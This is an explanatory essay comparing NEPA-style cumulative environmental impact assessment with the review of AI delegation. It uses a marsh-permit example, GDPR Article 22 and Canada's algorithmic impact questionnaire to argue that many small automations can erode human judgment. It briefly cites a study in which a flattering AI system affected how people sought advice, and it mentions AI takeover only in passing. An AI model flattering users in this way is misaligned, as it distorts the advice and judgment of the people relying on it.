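# Cumulative impact assessment from environmental law as a template for AI delegation

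## How environmental law reviews harm that no single project causes

Cumulative impact assessment is a procedure in environmental law for estimating what many separate actions together do to one resource, such as a wetland, a river or a herd of deer. Agencies use it because they approve projects one at a time, and many approvals can together ruin a resource even if each project does almost no damage. Handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems may produce a similar loss. A clinic that lets software read one kind of scan gives up very little human judgment, meaning people's practised ability to weigh a case, decide it and answer for the decision. If most clinics, benefit offices and schools did likewise, society might give up a great deal of that judgment without anyone having decided to. Whether the environmental procedure could help track such a loss depends on how it works,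 so this section begins with the American statute that other countries copied.

### What NEPA asks of an agency

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires U.S. federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their proposals before they decide. As amended through July 2025, the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) still requires a "detailed statement" on any proposal for legislation or other major federal action that significantly affects the quality of the human environment. The Act also created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that later wrote the government-wide rules for applying it.

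Federal action includes projects that an agency finances, assists, regulates or approves, as well as the agency's own rules, plans and programmes, under definitions that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 and reprinted in its *Terminology and Index* (2010). For example, a private company that wants to run ski lifts in a national forest needs a federal permit, so NEPA applies to its project. NEPA does not apply to a project that needs no federal money or permission, however much harm it does.

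The agency first decides how much review a proposal needs. Some proposals need no document, chiefly those in a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that the agency has already found to have no significant effect. If the agency expects a significant effect, it prepares an environmental impact statement. If it expects none, or does not know, it writes an environmental assessment, a concise public document that ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare the full statement. The 2025 text limits an assessment to one year and 75 pages. It limits a statement to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages if the proposal is extraordinarily complex. Agencies prepared about 45,000 assessments and 450 statements in a typical year, according to *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), the Council on Environmental Quality's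 handbook for officials who carry out these reviews.

A full environmental impact statement must describe the proposal's reasonably foreseeable effects, any unavoidable adverse effects, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. It must also compare the proposal with a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action. The no-action alternative describes the future without the proposal, which differs from the present because other people keep building and driving. When the U.S. Forest Service studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley, it found that additional cars, fireplaces and wood stoves would push air quality below state standards even without the resort, unless someone acted to prevent it.

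A dispute over the same resort led to the ruling that settled how far NEPA goes. The Forest Service's study recommended a version with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time. Washington's Department of Game thought the state's largest migratory deer herd could shrink by more than 50 per cent, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of up to 15 per cent. Most of that harm would come from private development around the resort, which the county and the state could regulate but the Forest Service could not. Four organisations sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to work out measures against the harm before it granted a permit.

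In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, holding that an agency that has properly identified and evaluated the damage may decide that other things matter more. The Court wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the skiing even if it meant losing 15 per cent, 50 per cent or all of the herd. NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The justices expected the procedure to influence decisions by giving officials and the public the facts. In the Methow Valley it also gave the county and the state notice of harm that only they could prevent. But the Act sets no level of harm at which an agency must reject a project.

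### The 1978 definition

In 1970, interim guidelines under NEPA warned that the effects of federal decisions could be "individually limited but cumulatively considerable". CEQ's 1978 rules defined a cumulative impact as the combined effect on the environment of the proposed action and all other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Each clause of this definition gives the analyst a separate task.

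The definition of cumulative impact begins with "the incremental impact of the action", so a specific proposal still triggers the review. The agency deciding on that proposal has to ask what its decision would add to the harm from other projects, but nobody has to investigate the general state of the river. If no agency has a decision to make, no one adds up the combined harm.

The agency then adds that increment to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions". Including past actions stops an analyst from treating a damaged river as a normal one. Future actions are harder to include, because someone has to decide which plans are likely enough to count. According to CEQ's handbook, analysts commonly counted only projects that already had funding or their own NEPA review, which left out many viable projects in early planning. Counting every project ever proposed would distort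 the assessment just as badly, by exaggerating the effects. CEQ advised analysts to build scenarios from zoning rules, water plans, permit records and experience elsewhere in the region, and to state their assumptions openly.

The next clause distinguishes cumulative review from an agency's other work. It requires the agency to count other actions "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person undertakes such other actions". Sediment in a river does the same harm to fish whether it comes from a private logger or a federal road. An agency that licenses a dam must therefore include the effects of farms, towns and private mines, even though it has no authority over them. The handbook cites a federal report which found that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Without this clause, each agency could truthfully report that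 its own share of the harm was small, and none would add up the total.

Under the last part of the definition, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over a period of time. CEQ applied this idea in its 1978 rules when it defined "significantly". An effect was significant if the agency could reasonably anticipate a cumulatively significant impact, and the agency could not avoid that finding by calling an action temporary or by breaking it into small parts. Accumulation therefore mattered both when the agency chose between the short assessment and the full statement and when it wrote the analysis. The rules also allowed "tiering", in which an agency writes one broad statement on a whole programme and then shorter ones on each project within it.

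This wording no longer binds American agencies. Behimer and Courchesne recount the changes in *NEPA Without CEQ*. CEQ first repealed the definition, in the rules printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), and the next administration reversed the repeal. In 2025 CEQ rescinded all its NEPA rules, and the Supreme Court, in *Seven County*, let agencies leave separate projects out of their reviews. Congress has since rewritten parts of the Act itself, in a bill that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. It is the largest overhaul of federal permitting in decades, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Waters (2026) explains in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* that the bill as introduced would have told agencies to exclude effects that are speculative, separate in time or place, or tied to other projects. Legal scholars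 who opposed the bill wrote to senators in November that a 494-page amendment had left it essentially intact (*The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026).

Cumulative impact assessment is doing better elsewhere. *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) searched the laws of 195 nations and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 national laws on environmental impact assessment.

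### Starting from the resource

The definition of cumulative impact did not include a method for assessing it, and agencies struggled for years to apply it. CEQ published a handbook in 1997 to help them. The handbook was not binding, as CEQ stated in the preface, but it shows what a careful assessment involves.

An ordinary review starts from the project and looks outward. The main change is that CEQ told analysts to start from whatever is being harmed, and to ask what else affects it. Nelson (2025), in *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems*, calls this starting point the "matter of concern". In one of CEQ's diagrams, a company proposes a power plant near a river where trout spawn. The analyst counts other activities if they affect the trout, regardless of their distance from the plant. An existing mine and a planned logging operation count because they would also affect the spawning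 area. The analyst may leave out a nearby farming district because its sediment enters the river below the spawning area.

Nelson observes that an ordinary review treats other people's effects as part of the "existing circumstances". A cumulative review separates those effects and shows who contributes what, which can embarrass people who had no part in the project and reveal harmful activities that no law controls.

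CEQ listed eight principles. Several restate the definition: analysts should count past, present and future actions, and the total of direct and indirect effects, no matter who causes them. Analysts should also study each resource, ecosystem or human community in its own terms. They should use natural or social boundaries, so that the study of a river covers its whole basin and not just one county's stretch of it. They should look past the life of the project, because acid can drain from a mine long after it closes. Since no one can trace every effect of an action, they should keep to the effects that matter, or in CEQ's phrase "count what counts". The two remaining principles concern how effects combine and how much more of them the resource can take.

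CEQ's list includes human communities, and the handbook gives the example of a neighbourhood whose character changes as federal and other offices are built around it. Under the 1978 rules, however, economic or social effects could not by themselves require an impact statement. An agency had to discuss them only if it was already preparing a statement and those effects were connected to physical ones.

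### How effects accumulate

Harm builds up when a second disturbance arrives before the resource has recovered from the first, so the rate of disturbances matters as much as their number. Loggers can cut a forest for centuries if it grows back between cuttings, but faster cutting can soon destroy it. CEQ classified effects both by whether they add together or interact and by how many projects cause them.

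| | Effects add | Effects interact |
|---|---|---|
| **One project** | Salt from a new road through a national park keeps draining onto the plants beside it | Toxic compounds from one source grow more concentrated up the food chain and do disproportionate harm to birds of prey and large mammals |
| **Many projects** | Farms, households and factories all draw down the same groundwater | Nutrients and heated water enter one river and feed an algal bloom, which removes more oxygen than the two would separately |

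Interaction can also reduce the harm to a resource, when one effect partly cancels another. Analysts can simply total effects that add up, but to assess effects that interact they need a model of how the resource responds, and a wrong model may mislead them more than having no model.

A cumulative assessment also needs a limit against which to judge the total effect. CEQ called this limit a threshold, meaning the level of stress beyond which the resource's desired condition degrades. Some thresholds are natural, such as the point at which a fishery can no longer replace itself, but others are standards based on the condition people want. CEQ conceded that finding a threshold is often difficult. Where there is no scientific threshold, the handbook tells analysts to compare the total effect with national, regional, state or community goals, which agencies, developers, interest groups and the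 public can help to define.

Choosing the baseline, the condition against which an analyst measures change, is similarly difficult. One baseline is the no-action alternative, the future without the project. CEQ also wanted the description of present conditions to cover past damage as far back as the data allow, which for most resources is not very far. Nelson and Shirley argue that the choice is partly one of values, since an analyst who compares a landscape with its state before colonisation will find far more damage than one who compares it with last year. They credit cumulative review with making this choice public, so that people can dispute it.

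### The eleven steps

CEQ arranged the work in eleven steps and fitted them into the three stages of an ordinary impact assessment.

*Scoping, or deciding what to study*

1. Identify the important cumulative effects issues and set the goals of the assessment.
2. Set the geographic area.
3. Set the time frame.
4. Identify other actions that affect the same resources, ecosystems and human communities.

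*Describing the affected environment*

5. Describe how each resource responds to change and how much stress it can withstand.
6. Describe the stresses on it and how they relate to regulatory thresholds.
7. Define a baseline condition.

*Determining the consequences*

8. Identify the important links of cause and effect between human activities and the resource.
9. Determine how large and how significant the cumulative effects are.
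10. Change the alternatives, or add new ones, to avoid, reduce or offset significant effects.
11. Monitor the effects of the chosen alternative and adapt its management.

Analysts go through these steps more than once. If they discover a mine in step 4, they may have to trace another chain of cause and effect in step 8, and the agency should go back and redesign the project in response to a finding in step 9. Steps 2 to 4 matter a good deal, though they look clerical, because they set the study's boundaries. An analyst who draws the boundaries too narrowly misses the problem, while very wide boundaries make the study unmanageable.

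### A marsh, one permit at a time

Suppose a 200-hectare coastal marsh protects a town from storm surges, but will stop doing so once it has lost 30 per cent of its original area, or 60 hectares. Landowners apply, one after another, for federal permits to fill 0.4 hectares each. Each permit removes 0.2 per cent of the original marsh, but the 150th brings the total loss to 60 hectares, and the marsh stops protecting the town.

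| Permit | Total area filled (hectares) | Share of original marsh lost | This permit's share of the marsh still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4 | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| 50th | 20 | 10% | 0.22% |
| 100th | 40 | 20% | 0.25% |
| 150th | 60 | 30% | 0.28% |

An official who reviews each project alone writes much the same report every time, finding that the landowner will fill 0.4 hectares, the marsh will lose a fraction of one per cent, and the impact is not significant. Updating the baseline to the marsh as it stands on the day of each application does not help. As the right-hand column shows, the 150th permit still removes only 0.28 per cent of what is left. All 150 findings of no significant impact are arithmetically correct, but the combined loss of marsh floods the town.

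An official who follows the cumulative method starts with the condition of the marsh. At the 75th application, the official would report that the marsh has lost 15 per cent of its original area, that half the margin is gone, and that at ten permits a year the rest will go in seven and a half years. Under the 1978 rules, the agency could no longer stop at a short assessment, because it would be reasonable to anticipate a cumulatively significant impact. The official would also have to count losses that don't appear in the permit files. If farmers who needed no federal permit had drained another 10 hectares, only 50 hectares of the margin would remain for permitted projects, and the marsh would fail at the 125th permit.

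The example assumes a known threshold, which most real cases lack. If ecologists knew only that the marsh would fail somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent, the critical permit could be anywhere from the 100th to the 200th. A cumulative review would still show the trend, but an applicant could reasonably dispute that the limit was near.

The count also doesn't settle who should bear the burden of protecting the marsh. The 150th landowner takes no more of it than the first did, so refusing that landowner protects the town but rewards those who applied early. An agency can avoid this by reviewing the whole permit programme before the first application (a "programmatic assessment" in American practice) and deciding then how much filling to allow and on what terms. However, NEPA does not require the agency to set a limit. After *Robertson*, an agency that had studied the marsh properly and published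 the result could lawfully grant both the 150th and 151st permits.

### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn named this pattern in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", before environmental law had a procedure for it. Kahn argued that a series of small market choices, each sensible to the person making it, can lead to a result that the same people would have rejected if offered it as a single choice. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers went by car, bus or plane when it suited them, and the railway lost its passengers and stopped running. No one ever had the chance to vote on whether the town should keep a service that worked in bad weather.

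In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied the phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" to environmental damage. One of his cases was coastal marshes, which owners converted parcel by parcel without anyone planning the total loss. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) quotes Odum on the first page of the introduction to its handbook on cumulative effects. When Congress debated the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the bill's supporters had already complained that the country was making important decisions about its environment in "small but steady increments".

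Kahn's railway differs from Odum's marshes because no official approved each traveller's decision to drive, so the law had no point at which it could require someone to add up the trips. In the illustrative marsh, each landowner needs a federal permit, and NEPA requires the official who grants it to add up the losses.

### European rules

The European Union divides the work among three directives, which are laws that its member states must put into effect. The directive on project assessment dates from 1985, took its present form in 2011 and was amended in 2014. It requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects, and the developer's report must cover how those effects build up with the effects of other existing or approved projects. This is narrower than CEQ's formula because it excludes projects that are foreseeable but not yet approved. Like NEPA, the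 directive prescribes a procedure but not a decision.

A 2001 directive adds strategic environmental assessment, the European counterpart of programmatic assessment. Public authorities must assess certain plans and programmes, in fields such as energy, transport and land use, before adopting them, and the report must cover cumulative and synergistic effects. Governments use strategic assessment far less often than project review, but Nelson notes that many scholars think it is a better place to manage cumulative effects, because the authority can compare possible futures over a larger area and a longer period while its choices are still open.

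The Habitats Directive of 1992 goes further than either. It covers a network of protected sites and requires an assessment of any plan or project likely to affect a site significantly, either alone or "in combination with other plans or projects". The authority may approve the project only if it has ascertained that the project will not harm the site's integrity. If the 200-hectare marsh were one of these sites, the official would have to consider each 0.4-hectare permit together with the others and refuse the first one for which such harm could not be ruled out. A government may make an exception for a project that has no alternative and serves an overriding public interest, but it must compensate for the damage.

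## The case for reviewing AI delegation in the same way

European law already protects people from some automated decisions, but only case by case, much as the official in the marsh example reviewed one permit at a time. Each person can ask for a review, and each review may reach the right answer, but nobody assesses the results together. Supporters of cumulative review want someone to do this for AI delegation, which means handing a decision, or the thinking behind it, to an AI system, whether or not a person formally signs it off. The argument draws on several writers, most of whom were worried about other harms, so applying their work to a loss of human judgment takes an extra step.

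### The right to a human review

The best-known protection is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

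Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to a self-employed carpenter. The carpenter can dispute the refusal by asking a bank employee to review the application and explaining that an injury lowered last year's income. If the employee knows how to assess loans, the carpenter may well get the loan. This right is valuable, and the case for cumulative review doesn't depend on denying that.

The word "solely" excludes many decisions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains it as processing without human intervention, so the Article does not cover a decision by an employee who really weighs the software's advice. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The British test is now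 whether there was "meaningful human involvement", according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. All these tests concern how a single case is handled.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, circulated a compromise that kept the prohibition. Its explanatory note adds that a firm could use the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). Member states agreed their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026),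 but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The package was still a proposal in late November (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*), so the 2016 wording still applies.

The April compromise illustrates how individual rights can stay the same while automation increases. If an easier exception led banks to automate another million loan decisions, every applicant would keep the same right to ask for a human, but software would make far more of the decisions.

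Reviews of individual decisions are a poor way to notice such a change. A reviewer learns whether one decision was right, but not whether the staff could have decided the case without the software, or whether fewer of them could do so than five years earlier. The cases that reach a reviewer are also unrepresentative, since they come from people who lost, knew that software was involved and thought it was worth complaining.

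Even good statistics on these reviews could mislead. Suppose a benefits agency automates its decisions, and claimants contest 5,000 of them a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. In the first year the reviewers are former caseworkers, and they spot 900 of the errors. Ten years later most of them have retired, and their successors, who have never decided a claim unaided, spot 600. The agency now reverses 12 per cent of contested decisions, down from 18 per cent. Anyone reading those figures would probably conclude that the software had improved. The right to a human review depends on people who can review decisions competently, and claimants cannot check whether the agency has them.

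Data protection law has enforcers who look beyond individual cases. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. But a regulator must find a breach before imposing a fine, and a society could delegate most of its decisions to AI without breaching anyone's rights.

### Harm to people the system never touches

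Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, traces the problem to the kinds of harm that the law recognises. She treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is set back. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to all the people of colour whom the system scans. Smuha argues that there is also societal harm, which this sum does not capture, because everyone, including people whom the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

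Legal enforcement mostly depends on victims complaining, and Smuha gives three reasons why they may not. People often don't know that a system has harmed them, or can't prove it, because they can't see how it works or even that an organisation is using it (the "knowledge gap problem"). Those who do know may find their own loss too small to be worth a lawsuit. Smuha calls this the "threshold problem", referring to the effort of going to court rather than an ecological threshold. Finally, people may have consented to the practice in return for a benefit, such as a free service, without knowing or caring what it does to others. This "egocentrism problem" also weakens any claim that someone else might bring on their behalf.

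The GDPR partly addresses these difficulties by allowing member states to let certain organisations complain without a mandate from any victim. However, as Smuha points out, the organisation must still show that somebody's rights have been infringed.

She then compares societal harm with pollution. Both can take years to appear, by which time the cause is hard to trace. A single instance of either may be fairly harmless, and the damage comes from repetition across a whole economy. Both also have many contributors, so there may be no single culprit. The contributors are particularly hard to disentangle in the case of AI, because several firms may have built the parts of one system, several employees may have shaped how one organisation uses it, and many organisations may be using similar systems at once.

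Environmental lawmakers faced this situation decades ago. A city resident may not mind a factory's smoke, but the smoke also harms people in the next country and people not yet born. Lawmakers therefore decided that protection should not depend on whether an individual was able and willing to sue, and they put more effort into preventing damage than into compensating for it. Smuha wants lawmakers to take a similar approach to AI's effects on society.

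### What AI policy could borrow

The first measure Smuha borrows from environmental law is the public impact assessment. A public authority considering an AI system for its decisions would have to study the system's likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it. The authority would publish the study and invite comments from anyone interested, whether or not the system might affect them personally. If it went ahead, it would evaluate the system regularly and open it to independent audit. Some AI laws now require assessments of individual systems, but Smuha complained that the first draft of the EU's AI Act judged each high-risk system in isolation.

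Smuha's second proposal is a monitoring body like the European Environment Agency, which collects information from national agencies and publishes it for lawmakers and the public. The agency grants no permits, but it can show whether Europe's air is getting better or worse, which no single permit office could do. The AI body would track how the spread of certain systems affects interests such as the rule of law in the short and long term. Smuha leaves open whether this should be a new agency or a task for existing ones, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities.

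Lastly, she proposes procedural rights modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental matters. Under the convention, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and may comment on certain decisions before the authority takes them. Members of the public may also go to court over a breach of these rules without proving personal injury. The AI version would cover systems that authorities buy from private firms, and would let people challenge an authority that had skipped its assessment. But Smuha notes that several jurisdictions never fully put the convention's right of court access into effect, and that in 2017 the committee overseeing the treaty found the EU itself at fault.

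On its own, Smuha's assessment would not be cumulative. It starts from one system that one authority wants to use, so it could easily repeat the marsh official's mistake. The monitoring body supplies the cumulative view, because it starts from the interest at risk and looks at everything that affects it. If each authority had to use the monitor's figures in its own assessment, the result would be close to what the Council on Environmental Quality asked of its analysts. An agency that wanted to automate its appeals would have to report both how much its plan added and how much other agencies had already done.

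Michael Froomkin, an American law professor, had made a similar comparison in the *University of Illinois Law Review* in 2015. He argued that mass surveillance resembles pollution because the people who install the cameras and collect the data don't suffer the harm they do to everyone else's privacy. He proposed that they publish "privacy impact notices", modelled on NEPA's environmental impact statements, before they begin. Like NEPA, the scheme would force disclosure and public discussion without banning anything, but it would go further by covering purely private projects and online spaces such as Facebook and Twitter. Smuha is more cautious about private firms. She thinks lawmakers should explore whether the procedural rights she proposes could apply to firms whose systems significantly affect an interest of society.

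### From the rule of law to human judgment

Neither writer proposed reviewing the loss of human judgment. Froomkin was concerned with privacy, and Smuha's three examples (facial recognition, the manipulation of voters, and decisions by public officials) are about equality, democracy and the rule of law.

Smuha comes closest to discussing the loss of human judgment in her example about officials. An official may make the final decision on a welfare claim with a system's advice, and be accountable for the decision's legality, but not know enough to assess whether the advice is justified. A backlog of cases makes this worse, because a thorough check then seems only to cause delay. Smuha objects that no one can properly answer for such a decision. But the official may never have understood the system, which is different from having once known how to decide welfare claims and lost that ability.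 Extending her argument to the loss of judgment therefore needs a separate argument.

That argument has to show that people with no connection to an AI system have a stake in the human judgment it replaces. Suppose a region has 20 clinics, each with five doctors who can read a certain scan. Every clinic plans to borrow readers from the others if its software fails, and the region needs 40 readers to cover a failure. A clinic that adopts the software keeps one reader in practice and lets the other four lose their skills. The first clinic to do this reduces the region's readers from 100 to 96, which makes nobody less safe. The 15th leaves exactly 40. When the 16th adopts the software, only 36 remain, and the plan fails for all 20 clinics, including the four that never adopted it.

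Other people rely on professional judgment in less dramatic ways. An appeal is worth little unless somebody on the tribunal can decide the case afresh. Trainees learn from colleagues who still practise, and inspectors often come from the profession they inspect. An organisation that stops exercising judgment reduces its own costs but leaves fewer people with that skill for everyone else to rely on. Froomkin described the harm surveillance does to privacy in the same way.

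Smuha's obstacles all apply here, and more strongly. In each of her examples some individual has a grievance, even if they don't know about it or don't bother to pursue it. The first clinic's patients may have no grievance, because they are better off if the software reads scans more accurately than the doctors did. A region could lose the doctors who read its scans without anyone having cause to complain, and a legal remedy that requires a complaint would never begin.

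The absence of victims is also a problem for the argument. Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback, and it isn't obvious who has done wrong if every clinic made a sensible choice and every patient gained from it. Supporters of review can answer that the landowners around the marsh and Kahn's railway travellers did nothing wrong either. Those travellers never got to choose between overall outcomes, and reviewing a whole sector before most of its members have delegated would offer that choice. People might look at the figures and decide they are happy to lose the skill, just as most people are happy not to know how to navigate by the stars.

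One reason to review delegation early is that lost skills are slow to rebuild. A clinic can cancel a software contract in months, but it takes years to train a doctor. The loss is also hard to notice at first, because experienced staff keep much of their skill for a while and can step in when something goes wrong. By the time they retire, there may be few people left to teach their replacements. Supporters of review can reasonably ask for a warning about skills that would take a generation to rebuild, like the one NEPA requires about irreversible commitments of resources.

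### Harm without a misbehaving system

Some writers on AI safety have reached a similar position, arguing that serious harm could build up through ordinary use. More of the field has studied sudden disasters, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), describes "systemic" risks, which arise from how society adopts AI, even if no single system behaves badly. One is "enfeeblement", in which people become dependent on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. This is closer to lost judgment than anything in Smuha's article. Grey and Segerie add that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across so many actors that traditional ways of holding people accountable do not work well. Smuha makes much the same point about many contributors.

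Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and employed. As AI systems take over the work, that reason weakens, and so does the influence people have as workers, consumers and voters. Losing influence in one area also speeds up its loss in others, because those with economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. Kulveit and his colleagues think people could permanently lose control of the institutions they depend on, even if AI improves only gradually and never tries to seize power.

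If they are right that losses reinforce one another, then the effects of delegation interact, as nutrients and heated water do in a river. A review of only hospitals, or only courts, would underestimate the total. But their argument is chiefly about people's bargaining power, which could decline even if everyone's judgment stayed excellent. It supports tracking a slow change across many institutions, but gives less support for choosing judgment as the thing to track.

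In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable AI system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's institutions to a threshold where a shock they could once have withstood brings them down. The marsh fails in the same way, because it looks adequate in calm weather and the town discovers the loss only in a storm.

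Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe how such a catastrophe could happen, but neither offers measurements showing that it is under way. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, ask why researchers have so little evidence on the question. They use "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a long history of use. They argue that safety assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. An assessor who samples a system's answers and finds nothing unacceptable can't conclude that the system is safe for years of daily use.

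Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harms escape notice. An assessor can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, while a gradual change in someone's confidence or reliance leaves no such record. Causes are also hard to separate, because a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they were already lonely. Finally, measuring a change over time requires choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline, the same choices that CEQ's handbook set out for environmental analysts.

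Li and colleagues list weaker independent judgment among the possible effects of repeated use, but the experiments they cite measured other things, and the results are mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of repeated conversations with a flattering AI system affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world company. Fang and colleagues followed chatbot users for four weeks and found no significant effect from the kinds of conversation they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so they couldn't tell which caused which. Li and colleagues accept that such findings do not show that repeated use is harmful, and present them as a reason for longer and better studies.

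They also expect companies to object that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products. They answer that the evidence required should match the role, so a tool for one isolated task would need less study than a permanent personal adviser. This is sensible if the concern is one user's relationship with one chatbot, but it works less well if the concern is judgment across a society. Software that reads a single kind of scan is a tool for one isolated task, and the 20 clinics lost their readers by adopting only such software. A rule that exempted small uses from study would need a separate count of them.

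### What the case needs to be true

The strongest version of the case is that people could regret the total effect of many delegations even if each one is an improvement. But a cumulative review is the right response only if judgment is a shared resource. If a clinic's skilled readers matter only to that clinic and its patients, its managers, insurers and courts can deal with the consequences. The example of the 20 clinics assumed that judgment is shared, and supporters would have to show that this is true in real professions.

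Someone must also be able to measure a decline. Even a rough count can show a trend, as it did for the marsh, but a reviewer would need to tell a profession with more judgment from one with less, and to separate the effects of delegation from those of staff shortages or poor training. Smuha concedes that harms of this sort are harder to measure than oil spills. She suggests breaking an abstract interest into parts, as the World Justice Project, a civil society organisation, does in its index comparing the rule of law between countries. In her article, she doesn't try to answer the empirical question of whether judgment can be broken up in the same way.

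Finally, the findings have to reach someone who can act on them, as the county and the state could in the Methow Valley. A report that scan-reading skills were fading across a country might go to a medical college, which could require regular unaided practice, or to a health ministry, which could pay clinics to keep staff who read scans. Someone would also have to write the report, but a private clinic buying software may not need the kind of official permission that triggers a review under NEPA.

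## What AI impact assessments now require, and what they leave uncounted

Lawmakers have already borrowed the environmental impact statement for AI. Canada and the United States make federal agencies study certain AI systems before using them. The European Union will soon require the same of many public bodies, and it already makes the largest technology companies assess the risks of their products. Whether lawmakers also borrowed cumulative impact assessment depends on what each study must count.

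### AI Now's proposal

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) offered government agencies a framework "similar to an environmental impact assessment" for overseeing automated decisions. An agency would list the automated systems it had or wanted, assess how each might affect fairness and the communities subject to it, and publish the results before buying a new system. The public could comment, outside researchers could examine the systems, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment.

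The plan kept NEPA's disclosure and public comment but not its requirement that an agency count what others are doing. This was reasonable for a plan concerned with bias, which an analyst can find by examining a single system. But an analyst has to look at many agencies to learn whether their staff can still decide cases. Combining the lists of systems would have helped with such a count, but the plan didn't require it.

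### Canada's questionnaire

Canada was an early adopter of AI impact assessments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

The most useful part of the directive for delegation is its test for when it applies. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells departments to ask whether a system "assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought" in a decision that could affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score or a summary of the file. It therefore covers many decisions that fall outside Article 22 of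 the GDPR, which is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

The directive has large exclusions, though. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the tax agency or the armed forces. It excludes older systems unless they have been significantly modified, and it exempts research, brainstorming and drafting documents, the tasks for which many officials probably use AI most. An official who no longer drafts without AI may lose some judgment too, but the directive does not treat drafting as a decision about a client.

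A department with a system in scope fills in the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk score places the system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement. Earning at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points lowers the risk score by 15 per cent.

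Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (high impact). The discount lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which puts it at Level II (moderate impact). Consultation accounts for only ten of the 75 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still earn the discount. If the department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score, so gaps in its knowledge make the system look safer.

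The questionnaire covers effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems. None of its listed risk areas covers the officers' ability to decide, or what other departments have automated. If all 97 institutions bought the same software to sort applications and gave the same answers, the last would receive the same score as the first, even though by then hardly any federal officer might be sorting applications by hand. The marsh official's 150 permits were likewise each judged without counting the others.

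Departments must publish their results and update them on a schedule. For a Level IV system, they also need specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee behind the directive, according to the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* The Treasury Board can therefore refuse a system, but only the highest-scoring systems go to it, and each score covers only one system.

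### Europe's assessment of fundamental rights

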